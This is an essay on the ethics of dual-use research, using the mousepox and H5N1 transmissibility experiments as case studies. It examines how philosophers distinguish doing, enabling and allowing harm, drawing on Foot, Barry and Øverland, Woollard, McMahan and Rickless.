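# Moral responsibility for harms that dual-use research makes possible

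## Dual-use research and the question of responsibility

Dual-use research is research whose results people could use for both great good and great harm. The best-known case is nuclear physics. The physicists who discovered fission and the chain reaction in the first half of the twentieth century understood that the same knowledge could yield energy or bombs. Some who worked on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, were unsure whether they should be taking part. Since 2001 most of the discussion has been about the life sciences, where a finding that helps one laboratory prepare for a disease may help someone else make the disease more dangerous.

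These cases are hard for moral philosophy because the researcher rarely does the harm. Another person or a virus does it, perhaps years later and in another country. Yet without the research, the harm might not have happened, or might have been smaller. Philosophers therefore ask when a researcher is responsible for such harm, and whether making a harm possible is morally different from causing it. They also ask how much the research's benefits matter to either question.

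### What counts as dual use

Almost any piece of knowledge could serve some bad purpose, as the bioethicist Michael Selgelid points out at the start of Rappert and Selgelid's essay collection *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). This is the reason for the narrower phrase "dual-use research of concern", which covers only research whose malicious use could be catastrophic.

In another chapter of the book, the philosopher Seumas Miller draws the line more exactly, using the example of the first baseball bat. Someone designs the bat for a game, and someone else hits a person over the head with it. The case has the basic structure of dual use, with a primary user who has a good purpose and a secondary user who has a bad one, but Miller thinks the bat has dual-use potential only in a trivial sense. A man with a bat can hurt only a few people, and its invention added nothing to what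 an attacker could already do, since people have always hit each other with solid objects. Gunpowder, by contrast, gave people a new way of killing, and a large enough charge kills many at once.

Both conditions are necessary. Without the novelty condition, a factory making another batch of ordinary explosives would be doing dual-use research, and so would the designer of a new lockpick if the harm did not have to be great. Together, the conditions limit the question of responsibility to people whose discoveries have increased what people can do to one another. Miller also excludes guns and other objects designed as weapons, because harm is their primary use.

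In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) defines the dual-use problem rather than dual-use research. An agent faces this problem when the agent's project is likely to create or spread scientific knowledge, people could use that knowledge in both morally desirable and morally undesirable ways, and the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether the agent may go ahead. Journal editors, funders and governments face the problem as well as scientists. If the risk is so slight that the agent may clearly proceed, the case does not meet the definition, even if misuse is a real possibility.

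In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (2022), an essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Sam Weiss Evans argues that all research is inherently dual use, and that rules built around lists of known dangers draw attention away from where new ones are likely to arise. This argument is mainly about where to look for dangers, so it does not refute Miller, who asks which cases pose a serious moral dilemma. But it does expose a practical limit of Miller's narrow definition, since a scientist planning an experiment may not know whether the result will be harmful and new.

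American regulators now use a different category. A policy dated 20 July (United States Government, 2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is work that could have significant negative consequences for society and that makes, or has a substantial risk of making, a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways. ASPR, the federal preparedness agency, says on its page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy replaced a 2024 one on dual-use research of concern. The category depends on what an experiment produces, and it applies whether the harm would come from a terrorist or a leak.

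### The mousepox and H5N1 experiments

Australian scientists genetically altered the mousepox virus to make mice infertile, because plagues of mice periodically overrun parts of the country. Nicholas Evans (2015) reports in *Dual-use decision making* that the altered virus instead killed all the vaccinated mice and 60 per cent of the mice with a genetic resistance. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, and vaccination is the chief defence against smallpox, the worry was that somebody might make a smallpox virus that the vaccine could not stop.

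The scientists had not been reckless about procedure. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, an institutional biosafety committee and a government committee reviewed the proposal in advance. The scientists told the committees that a virus lethal to the mice was possible but unlikely, and neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment. After the experiment, the scientists consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress the result, and the Australian government did not object. The paper came out in February 2001. One of the scientists, Ron Jackson, later said that four earlier papers had described similar effects in pox viruses. If so, Miller's novelty condition becomes a matter of degree, and much depends on how far the mousepox paper went beyond what readers could have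 worked out from the earlier four.

People disagreed about publishing the result, as Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recount in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. The Australian government feared that if the result went unpublished, another group might accidentally produce the same effect in a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some critics thought the information could only endanger society. Others, from the same institution as the original team, thought the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. Some experts thought the original paper was valuable because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

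The other case is a pair of experiments on H5N1, a bird flu. Lewis and colleagues cite 454 deaths among 860 laboratory-confirmed human cases since 2003. The toll had stayed down because the virus did not pass reliably from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it might start to do so in nature. They worked with ferrets, which stand in for humans in influenza research, and in 2011 both teams reported altered viruses that spread between ferrets through the air. Unlike the mousepox researchers, who were surprised by their result, both teams were looking for the dangerous property they found.

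The dispute that followed was at first about publication. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended leaving out the details of the methods. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, its chair explained that the likely harm of full publication seemed to outweigh the benefits. The government passed the recommendation on to the journals *Science* and *Nature* on 20 December 2011, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 reached the opposite conclusion, and in March the board reversed its position. Its members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, but 6 of 18 still opposed publishing certain details of Fouchier's. Selgelid mentions two reasons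 for the reversal: the revised papers included more about public health benefits, and the airborne strains turned out not to be deadly to ferrets, contrary to what much of the earlier public discussion had assumed. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza scientists announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments that make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. In the announcement, reproduced in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), they said that the benefits needed to be explained clearly and that governments needed time for discussion. They also acknowledged public fear that the virus could escape from the laboratory. The moratorium was still in place a year later, on 23 January 2013, when forty scientists declared it over for countries that had dealt with the safety questions, as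 reported in *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease policy centre. The United States was not yet among those countries.

### Senses of "responsible"

People who argue over whether Fouchier or the mousepox scientists are "responsible" for some future epidemic may mean different things by the word. An everyday case helps to separate these meanings. Anna leaves a ladder against her garden wall overnight, and a burglar uses it to climb into the house next door.

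Anna is causally responsible for the burglary in the sense that leaving the ladder out helped cause it. This is a factual claim and does not imply that she is to blame. A storm that flattened the garden fence could be causally responsible in the same sense.

Backward-looking responsibility is being open to blame, or to a demand for justification, for something that has happened. The next morning Anna's neighbour can ask her to explain herself. How good her explanation is depends partly on whether she knew of other burglaries in the street.

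Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to take care that something does or does not happen. If Anna had a duty to put the ladder away, she had it before the burglar came, and equally on all the nights when none did.

Legal liability is a separate matter because it depends on whether the law allows a court to punish Anna or make her pay. A legislature could exempt people in her position from liability, or make them pay no matter how careful they were.

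Any of these can be present without the others. If Anna chains the ladder up and the burglar cuts the chain, her ladder still contributed to the burglary, but she did what she ought to have done and can fully justify her conduct to her neighbour. If she forgets to chain it up and no burglary follows, she has still failed in a duty, but there is no burglary to blame her for.

Much of the debate over dual-use research concerns forward-looking responsibility, because the worst harms people fear from such research have not happened. Kelley (2006), in *Infectious Disease Research and Dual-Use Risk*, argues that a researcher's good intentions do not remove this responsibility. Kelley replies to the objection that nobody can have a duty to guard against what nobody could foresee by arguing that misuse is foreseeable in a general way, even though its probability is hard to estimate. The evidence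 includes earlier attacks with anthrax and nerve gas, and decades-old journal articles on dangerous bacteria found in former terrorist camps in Afghanistan. This supports a duty to think ahead and take precautions, but it does not establish how much blame a researcher would deserve if the precautions failed.

Some forward-looking duties come with a job. Miller calls these institutional responsibilities and gives the example of a laboratory assistant, who is responsible for cleaning the test tubes whether or not he or she does it. The United States Government has now written many such duties into its funding rules. Lead researchers must assess their own proposals for dangerous gain-of-function research and attest to the result in writing. If such research arises unexpectedly, they must halt it and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can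 lose eligibility for federal life sciences funds for up to five years, even if nobody is harmed.

### Two routes from the laboratory to the victim

Now suppose that no burglar comes, and the wind blows Anna's ladder through her neighbour's greenhouse. Anna's act again leads to harm, but this time there is no other wrongdoer. There is also no intervening agent, which is a person who, like the burglar, makes a free choice that comes between Anna's act and the harm.

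Research can reach its victims in both ways. Someone may read a paper and use it to make a weapon, or a virus may escape from a laboratory and spread from one person to the next. Miller reserves the term "dual use" for harm that comes through another person's choice. A disaster such as the one at the Chernobyl nuclear plant is not dual use in his sense, because it has no malevolent secondary user, although it may well involve negligence. (His main moral principle, that one should not foreseeably give others the means to do great harm, is likewise about other people's choices.)

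Miller's restriction is a choice about how to use a word, and it leaves open which kind of harm a researcher has more reason to worry about. In the H5N1 debate people worried about both, and Nicholas Evans writes that "intentional or accidental release" could be devastating. With mousepox, people worried mostly about misuse, since someone would have to apply the idea to another virus.

The routes can also combine. Michael Osterholm, a member of the American advisory board, told CIDRAP in 2013 that he was concerned not only about terrorists but also about vaccine companies and universities with poorer safety measures. They might take up the published work and handle the virus less carefully than Fouchier and Kawaoka did. In that case, someone's free choice comes between the original research and the harm, but that person means well, and the harm results from accident and contagion.

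### The benefit defense

Researchers under criticism usually point to the good that their work may do. "The benefit outweighs the risks," Kawaoka said when the moratorium ended. A few months earlier, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, had called the studies "essential for pandemic preparedness". How much the H5N1 work has achieved is disputed. Either way, both claims weigh benefits against risks, so they accept that the risks remain. Kawaoka added that the researchers understood the risk and took every precaution, and the article made official approval and safe conditions requirements for resuming the work. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that nobody independent had weighed the benefits against the risks.

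The same kind of disagreement, in which both sides accept that risks count, returned in 2026. The United States Government holds that in some clear cases the potential benefits of research do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research anywhere. The American Society for Microbiology responded that shutting down whole categories of work would make the country less able to deal with outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

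The benefit defense makes the bolder claim that because research has benefits, the researcher may disregard its risks, or that the risks are no longer the researcher's concern. It resembles what Douglas calls scientific isolationism, the view that scientists may decide what to study or publish without morally appraising its likely uses. Douglas finds this view in a remark by Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He also attributes it to the Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin, who held that the use and misuse of knowledge belong to politicians, engineers and technologists. The two views differ in that a consistent isolationist sets aside the good uses of research along with the bad, while someone who relies on the benefit defense has considered the uses and appeals to the good ones.

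A natural reply is that benefits do not cancel harms. This can mean at least four things, which invented numbers help to distinguish. Suppose a project will bring benefits worth 10 on some scale, and its expected harm (the badness of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then summed) is 4.

1. Researchers must still count the risks. The project is worth 6 and not 10, and anyone who mentions only the 10 has left something out.
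2. Benefits do not justify a risk if one could have the same benefits without it. Suppose a safer version of the project would also bring 10, with an expected harm of 1. The riskier version still comes out ahead of doing nothing, but its benefits are no argument for the extra 3.
3. Gains to some people do not make up for losses to others. The 10 may go to people who will get a better vaccine and the 4 to people who will never see it. Nobody in the second group is compensated by a sum done over both.
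4. Harms that the benefits outweigh still leave duties behind. Even if it is right to go ahead, the researcher may owe something to the people whom the work endangers or hurts, such as a warning beforehand or help afterwards.

A person can hold some of these views without the others. Someone who cares only about the total of gains and losses will want every risk counted and every needless risk removed, but may think it doesn't matter who bears a loss. Someone else may accept that a large gain to many people can justify a loss to a few, and also think that those few then have a claim on the people who went ahead with the research.

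## How doing, enabling and allowing harm are told apart

Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, illustrates the difference between doing and allowing harm with someone late for a meeting, who may not knock people over on the way but need not stop to catch a falling stranger. Doing harm means bringing it about through an unbroken causal sequence that begins with one's own action, while allowing harm means failing to prevent it when one could have.

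When a stranger uses a researcher's published method in an attack, the researcher's part does not clearly count as either doing harm or allowing it. The researcher acted, and the attack may have depended on that action, but the stranger carried it out. Philosophers often say that such a researcher enables harm, but they disagree about what enabling is, and some count it as a kind of allowing. Many people think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, so a researcher's defence may depend on whether the research is more like doing harm or allowing it.

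### Four versions of the rolling cart

Much of the debate relies on small changes to one story, which goes back to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. A cart rolls down a hill and injures Bill, who is sitting at the bottom. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, discusses four versions from Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's book *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016). The versions differ in how the cart comes to hit Bill and in the role of a woman called Sue.

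1. Push: The cart is standing at the top of the hill. Sue pushes it.
2. Stay Back: The cart is already rolling. Sue could put a rock in its way, but doesn't.
3. Remove: The cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it. Sue takes the rock away.
4. Dislodge: The cart is standing at the top of the hill with a rock holding its wheel in place. Sue takes the rock away, and the cart starts to roll.

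In Push, Sue acts and the cart's motion comes from her, whereas in Stay Back she does nothing and the motion comes from somewhere else. Remove separates these two features, because Sue acts but the cart was already on its way to Bill. In Dislodge, she makes the same movement as in Remove, but nothing was heading for Bill until she made it. If Remove and Dislodge belong in different categories, the reason must be what was already happening on the hill. Unlike in Push, gravity supplies all the force in Dislodge, so the case also tests whether someone who does harm has to provide the energy for it.

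Philosophers almost all agree that Sue does harm in Push and allows it in Stay Back. They disagree about Remove.

### Foot's harmful sequences

Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article on abortion began the modern debate, starts from the idea that people trace an injury or a death to a particular sequence of events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she distinguishes four relations a person can have to such a sequence: starting it, keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, removing something that would have stopped it, and failing to stop it. Foot counts the first two as doing harm and the last two as allowing harm. She calls the third enabling.

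On this account Sue allows harm in both Remove and Stay Back, even though she acts only in Remove. Foot is not trying to separate actions from omissions. An actor who fails to turn up has done nothing, but he has spoiled the performance himself rather than merely let something else spoil it.

In Dislodge, Sue removes an obstacle, as people do in cases of enabling, but no cart was already rolling for it to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar case from Samuel Rickless, who follows Foot in treating the removal of obstacles as allowing. An innocent man is standing on a gallows with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor. Rickless says that the person who pulls the lever starts a fatal sequence, since none was under way before. By the same reasoning, Sue does harm in Dislodge.

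Foot's early version was too narrow because it depended only on who had started the sequence. Woollard imagines a rockslide that sends a heavy rock down a tunnel towards a fork, where a man is trapped in one branch and the other is empty. Jones reaches through a hole and pushes the rock into the man's branch. Jones did not start the rockslide, and the man might have died even if Jones had done nothing, but Jones has obviously killed him. Foot later dealt with such cases by adding that a person can also do harm by keeping a sequence going, because this starts a new stage of it.

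With this addition, Foot needs to explain why Sue does harm if she gives a slowing cart another shove but only allows it if she takes away the rock in front of it. In either case, the cart would have stopped if Sue had stayed at home. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the debate, suggests that Foot's account is really about whether the sequence is independent of the agent, but that she never explains what independence is. It can't simply mean that the danger existed before the agent acted. Warren Quinn gives the example of a man who usually lights his aged neighbour's furnace before the fuel runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man has allowed the death, although it would be odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before he left.

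### Two tests and three categories

Barry and Øverland think the trouble comes from having only two categories, doing and allowing harm, and they propose two tests. A case passes the test of relevant action if the explanation of how the agent was relevant to the victim's injury refers to something the agent did, rather than something the agent didn't do. It passes the test of complete causal process if an intact sequence links the agent's action to the injury. The agent does harm if the case passes both tests and allows harm if it passes neither. If there is a relevant action but no complete causal process, the agent enables harm, which Barry and Øverland treat as a third category.

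In Remove, the relevant action is taking away the rock. If Sue had kicked the rock into a tree, a complete process would have run from her to the tree, but none runs from her through the cart to Bill, so she enables harm. In Dislodge, she gives the cart no energy either, but Barry and Øverland say that releasing stored energy can also form a complete process, and so she does harm.

Part of their case rests on how people judge these stories. They hold that everybody agrees about clear cases, and judges them the same way whether or not the agent knew of the danger, but that people disagree about in-between cases, where the agent's knowledge makes a difference. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, 2014) reports experiments in which online participants in the United States classified such stories. Each participant read one story, in which a man called John either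 knew that someone would be hurt and could easily have avoided it, or could not have known. The experiments also included a new story, Interpose, in which John puts down a rock that stops the victim getting out of the cart's way.

The first 240 participants could answer only "doing harm" or "allowing harm". Of those who read Remove, 63 per cent chose "doing" when John knew and 20 per cent when he could not have known. Another 240 people could also choose "enabling harm", with these results:

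| Story | What John knew | Doing | Allowing | Enabling |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Push | Knew | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| Push | Could not have known | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Stay Back | Knew | 3% | 77% | 20% |
| Stay Back | Could not have known | 3% | 80% | 17% |
| Interpose | Knew | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Interpose | Could not have known | 7% | 17% | 77% |
| Remove | Knew | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Remove | Could not have known | 13% | 23% | 63% |

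Only 30 people read each version, so "enabling" leads "doing" by a single person when John knowingly removes the rock. Still, more people chose "enabling" for Interpose and Remove than for Stay Back. The result for Push conflicts with Barry and Øverland's claim in their 2016 book that pushing the cart is doing harm whatever the agent foresaw. In the earlier experiment, more than half of the participants called it enabling when John could not have known about the victim. Perhaps "enabling" seemed a kinder description of what a blameless man did. Experiments published by Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong in 2008 also showed that people more readily describe morally bad behaviour as doing harm. If judgments of blame affect the answers in this way, the survey is weak evidence about where the causal line falls in both Remove and Push.

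Woollard makes a different objection, that both tests leave too much unexplained. Suppose a parent fails to collect his children from school on time because he was playing with a puppy. Playing with a puppy is an action, but the parent has still only failed to do something. Barry and Øverland can reply that he is relevant because he did not collect the children. This is surely right, but their test does not provide a way to pick out that fact rather than the one about the puppy, or to determine what makes it a fact about not doing something.

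The other test relies on transfers and releases of energy. Woollard asks what these have in common that lets both form part of a complete process, and points out that many complete processes have little to do with energy, such as a registrar marrying a couple, somebody donating money through an online bank, or a legislature enacting a law. Barry and Øverland deliberately leave such cases aside. That may be reasonable for a book that starts from examples of carts on hills, but it is a serious gap when the subject is research. Nobody would assess a scientific author's responsibility by tracing energy, because a paper affects the world through what people learn from it.

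### When the obstacle belongs to someone

The Remove case leaves open who put the rock on the hill. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan discusses cases in which someone removes protection or life support, and he thinks it matters a good deal where the protection came from.

In McMahan's best-known example, a person jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. If the jumper's enemy drags the net away, he seems to kill the jumper. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, he seems only to let the jumper die. McMahan concludes that removing protection counts as allowing harm if the person who removes it also provided it, and the protection either needs further help from that person to keep working or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise, removing it counts as doing harm. The firefighter meets the condition because he provided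 the net and, although it stands up by itself, it has not yet caught anyone. The enemy fails it because he did not provide the net.

The enemy's malice and the firefighter's aim of saving lives may influence how people describe what each of them does. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* addresses this worry with a pair of cases in which the motive is the same. A man needs a net to save his wife from another burning building. He merely allows the jumper to be hurt if he takes back his own net, but he does harm if the net he takes belongs to the jumper.

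Woollard uses the same idea against Barry and Øverland. Victor is trapped on a slope with a boulder rolling towards him, and a parked car is in its way. Bob drives the car off, and the boulder crushes Victor. If the car is Bob's, Woollard says that he enables the harm, which she counts as a kind of allowing. If it is Victor's, she says that Bob does harm, even though he neither transfers energy to Victor nor releases any. The missing car is usually only a condition for the sequence that kills Victor, not part of it. But people can normally expect others to leave their belongings alone while they are using them, and Woollard thinks this makes the absence of Victor's own car substantial enough to be part of the sequence. Driving it away then connects Bob to the death.

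Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, replies that Bob enables harm whoever owns the car. Taking Victor's car is worse because it violates Victor's property rights and because Bob would sacrifice more by giving up his own car. But two acts in the same category can differ in how bad they are. For example, two people who allow a child to drown both allow harm, even if one could have saved the child easily and the other only by losing both legs.

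Barry also has a methodological reason for leaving ownership out of the definitions. Philosophers draw these distinctions to ask whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Everyone already agrees that violating someone's property rights is worse than not violating them, so if ownership helps decide what counts as doing harm, part of the answer is built into the definition. This seems a good reason to sort acts without considering ownership first, and then ask what difference ownership makes. Woollard's example does show, however, that establishing only that Bob "enabled" the death leaves most of the moral question unanswered.

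### Causes and background conditions

In one common sense of "cause", Sue caused Bill's injury in Remove, though it may seem that she only enabled it. On the counterfactual account of causation, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Bill would have been fine if Sue had left the rock where it was.

The same is true of Stay Back, where Bill would have been fine if she had moved a rock into the cart's path, and of anyone whose houseplants die for lack of water. On John Mackie's account, a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the effect, so the failure to water is also a cause. Causing in this wide sense therefore includes doing, enabling and allowing. There also seems to be a narrow sense in which only people who do harm cause it. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, uses a distinction of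 this kind to defend the view that a doctor who withdraws life support allows the patient to die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still unclear how to spell out the narrow sense.

A researcher who says "my paper didn't cause the attack" may mean either that the attack would have happened without the paper or that the researcher did not do harm. If the attack would not have happened without the paper, the paper caused it in the wide sense, even though the attacker caused it too. But that does not show that the researcher did harm.

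A person can do harm even if the same harm would have happened without their action. In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin called Sassan shoots Victor while a colleague stands across the street, ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Sassan kills Victor, even though Victor would still have died if Sassan had held his fire.

In ordinary speech, people tend to call something a cause when it departs from the normal state of things, and to treat everything else the event depended on as background. After a barn fire they mention the dropped match and not the oxygen, although the barn needed both to burn. If the fire had been in a sealed chamber that staff kept free of oxygen, they would probably mention the oxygen leak. Woollard relies on a similar thought about what people normally expect when she treats the absence of Victor's own car as more than a condition.

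Psychologists have tried to work out when people say "enable" rather than "cause". Barry and colleagues describe experiments in which Phillip Wolff showed people animations of fans blowing on a boat in a pool. In Wolff's theory, people say "cause" when a force moves something to a place it had no tendency to go, and "enable" when the force helps it go where it was already tending to go. Steven Sloman and colleagues propose instead that "A enables B" implies that B needed A and also had other causes.

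Both theories fit the way people talk about misuse. A published method is one of several things an attacker needs, along with materials and the wish to hurt people. Wolff's theory also suggests a distinction among readers. Someone who already wanted to poison people and was looking for a way resembles a boat that was moving before the fans came on. Someone who got the idea from the paper is more like a boat at rest, and people might be more willing to say that the paper caused what he did.

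### Removing an obstacle and supplying the means

According to Barry and colleagues, psychologists who study the word "enable" have noticed that it can mean either "help" or something like "make possible". Philosophers also use it in two ways, which can cause confusion about research.

Rickless holds that a person enables harm by removing an obstacle that would otherwise have prevented an existing sequence of events from leading to a harm the person foresees. The case Remove is the model example, provided that Sue knows about Bill. A researcher would enable harm in this way by taking a stock of vaccine out of a town where an epidemic was already spreading.

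"Enabling" is also used for giving another person the means or opportunity to do harm. Barry gives the example of a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its population. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* discusses the same kind of case, in which an "enabling agent" acts wrongly only because of the risk that their conduct will enable somebody else to do wrong. Anna's ladder was a means of this kind for the burglar, and a dangerous method published in a journal is one too if a reader later uses it.

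Even if an attacker's ignorance counts as an obstacle that publication removes, publication differs from Remove in what must happen next. Once Sue has taken the rock away, the cart needs nothing more to reach Bill, but someone who has just read a paper still has to decide to use it, find the materials and go through with the attack. Before publication there may have been no plan for the ignorance to hold back. The comparison with Remove is better when a group has already decided to attack and has everything it needs except one missing step. Even then, it is hard to apply McMahan's question about who provided the protection, or Woollard's about whose it was, because the future victims neither set up their attackers' ignorance nor owned it.

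A conclusion about removing obstacles does not automatically hold for supplying means. Rickless argues that enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it, but he is talking about threats that already exist. Anyone who cites him to defend publishing a dangerous method would first have to show that publication lets an existing threat cause harm, whereas the objection is that it helps create a new one. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Barry and Øverland think that knowingly giving others the means to do harm is a particularly problematic way of contributing to it, but this does not count against a firefighter who removes an obstacle to harm by moving a net.

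### Four research acts

None of these accounts is about laboratories, so applying them to research takes some interpretation. Suppose a researcher publishes a method, and a reader uses it to hurt people. Another sends a sample to a colleague, who uses it to hurt people. A third lets a virus out of the laboratory by accident, and people fall ill. A fourth learns that a natural virus is about to reach a town and tells nobody.

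| Act | Foot | McMahan | Barry and Øverland | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method | Doing, or none of her categories | Not covered | Enabling | Doing, unless the reader's choice breaks the sequence |
| Sharing a sample | Doing, or none of her categories | Not covered | Enabling | Doing, unless the colleague's choice breaks the sequence |
| Releasing a pathogen by accident | Doing | Depends on the containment | Doing | Doing |
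| Withholding a warning | Allowing | Not covered | Allowing | Allowing |

How Foot's account classifies publication depends on where the harmful sequence begins. If it begins with the paper, the author started it and has done harm. If it begins when the reader decides to attack, the author did not start it or keep it going, and at the time of publication nothing was yet under way for the author to unblock or fail to stop. The case then fits none of her four relations. Barry and Øverland's tests give a clearer result, at least assuming the reader's decision interrupts the causal process, as the dictatorship's does in the arms case.

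Woollard's account has the opposite problem to Foot's. Publishing, reading and attacking are all actions, and none is the mere absence of an obstacle, so her rules alone would link the author to the victims by an unbroken sequence. They would do the same for the designer of Miller's baseball bat, which is hard to believe. Avoiding this requires a further principle about how an intervening agent's choice affects a sequence.

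Sharing a sample is similar in structure, but the physical connection is closer because material from the researcher's own freezer ends up in the victims. This makes a complete causal process easier to imagine, but the colleague still has to decide to misuse the sample before it hurts anyone. If the parcel leaks in the post and infects a driver, no such decision intervenes, and the sender has done harm on Barry and Øverland's tests, however carefully they packed it.

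An accidental release looks most like Dislodge, because the researcher only lets go of a virus that then spreads from patient to patient without help. Being an accident doesn't change its category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a driver who hits someone without noticing has still killed that person. Judging by the answers about Push, many people may resist saying the same of a blameless researcher.

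McMahan's criterion gives a strange result if the researcher runs the laboratory and provides its containment, which works only while someone keeps the fans on. Switching off the fans would count as allowing harm, because the researcher provided the protection and it needs more from the researcher to keep working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with the gallows, where a hangman who owned the trapdoor might turn out merely to allow the prisoner's death. Rickless's view of the gallows seems right for the laboratory too. The virus was not on its way to anyone until the researcher let it out, so letting it out started the harmful sequence.

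On every account that covers Stay Back, a researcher who keeps quiet about a natural virus allows harm, as Sue does in that case. The accounts differ if the researcher has already scheduled an alert to the health authorities and then cancels it. Foot would still count this as allowing harm, now by removing an obstacle to it. Barry and Øverland would call it enabling, because there is a relevant action. McMahan would count it as allowing harm because the alert was the researcher's own and had not yet gone out, whereas deleting a colleague's alert would be doing harm.

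Withholding a warning is also different when the danger comes from the researcher's own earlier act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has poisoned a teapot. A man will drink from it unless she warns him. If she stays silent, she will have killed him, although her silence is not itself a killing. The philosopher Hanna argues that such silence is neither doing harm nor merely allowing it. If the woman can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning, it seems that she must warn him, whereas someone merely choosing whom to rescue should save the five. Yet she may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver her warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. If staying silent were the same as killing the five, running over the one would be the lesser evil. A researcher who says nothing after noticing that a virus has escaped from their own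 laboratory is in much the same position as the poisoner.

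## Whether enabling harm is as serious as doing it

Most people think it wrong to break a stranger's arm to save one's own, or even to save the arms of two other people. Letting a stranger's arm break for the same reasons seems more acceptable. Barry and colleagues use this example to explain the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The dispute about enabling harm is over which standard applies to someone like Sue in Remove, who takes away the rock that would have stopped the cart.

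The example involves two possible justifications, what one would sacrifice by holding back and the greater good of other people. It also matters what one owes the victim afterwards. Enabling harm could resemble doing it in one of these three respects and allowing it in another, and philosophers disagree partly because they have tested different ones.

How hard an act is to justify also differs from how much blame people deserve for doing it without justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Warren Quinn's example of police entering a home without permission. This is easier to justify than an ordinary citizen doing the same, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, someone who takes away the rock out of spite may deserve as much blame as a murderer, even if enabling harm is generally easier to justify than doing it.

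### The argument that enabling is like allowing

Rickless (2011), in *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm*, defends what he calls the Equivalence Hypothesis, that enabling harm, in his sense of removing an obstacle to an existing threat, is morally equivalent to allowing it. His argument, reconstructed from the cases that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, goes roughly like this:

1. It is normally wrong to do harm to one person in order to save five, but normally permissible to allow harm to one person in order to save five.
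2. A doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it. The doctor may disconnect the first patient to save the five.
3. The doctor removes an obstacle to a death that was already on its way, so the weaker standard applies to at least some removals of obstacles.
4. Where removing an obstacle seems as bad as killing, something else explains why.

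In one example, a firefighter sets up a net to catch a jumper, and the jumper's enemy drags it away. The enemy seems to be a killer, but Rickless thinks his malice distorts people's judgment of what he does. If a passer-by with no malice moved the net to catch five other people, Rickless thinks this would be no worse than allowing the jumper to die.

Foot has a more general reason for the same conclusion. People have rights against interference and rights to help, and it usually takes more to justify interfering with someone than to justify not helping. She thinks interfering means interrupting an existing course of events and starting a new one. Sue leaves the cart on its existing course, so on this view she deprives Bill of help without interfering with him. That is plausible if the rock happened to be on the hill. But if Bill had built a barricade to protect himself, removing it would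 surely interfere with him, even if the cart was already rolling. Foot may not have meant her view to cover such a case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Woollard has argued that Foot did not regard every removal of a barrier as enabling.

Matthew Hanser's account can accommodate the barricade case. He puts Sue's act in a separate category, "preventing people from being saved", which he considers morally equivalent to allowing harm if other things are equal. Other things are not equal if the person who takes away what the victim needs doesn't own it. This is a considerable qualification, because it allows Hanser to agree that removing an obstacle is in many cases worse than simply failing to help.

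In *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2015) argues that they are not. One of his objections is that some cases used to support equivalence are too similar to the trolley problem. In the usual version of that problem, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. Many people think the bystander may do this, even though it kills someone. If moving a net away from one person to save five is like turning the trolley, then the permissibility of moving the net does not show that doing so falls short of doing harm.

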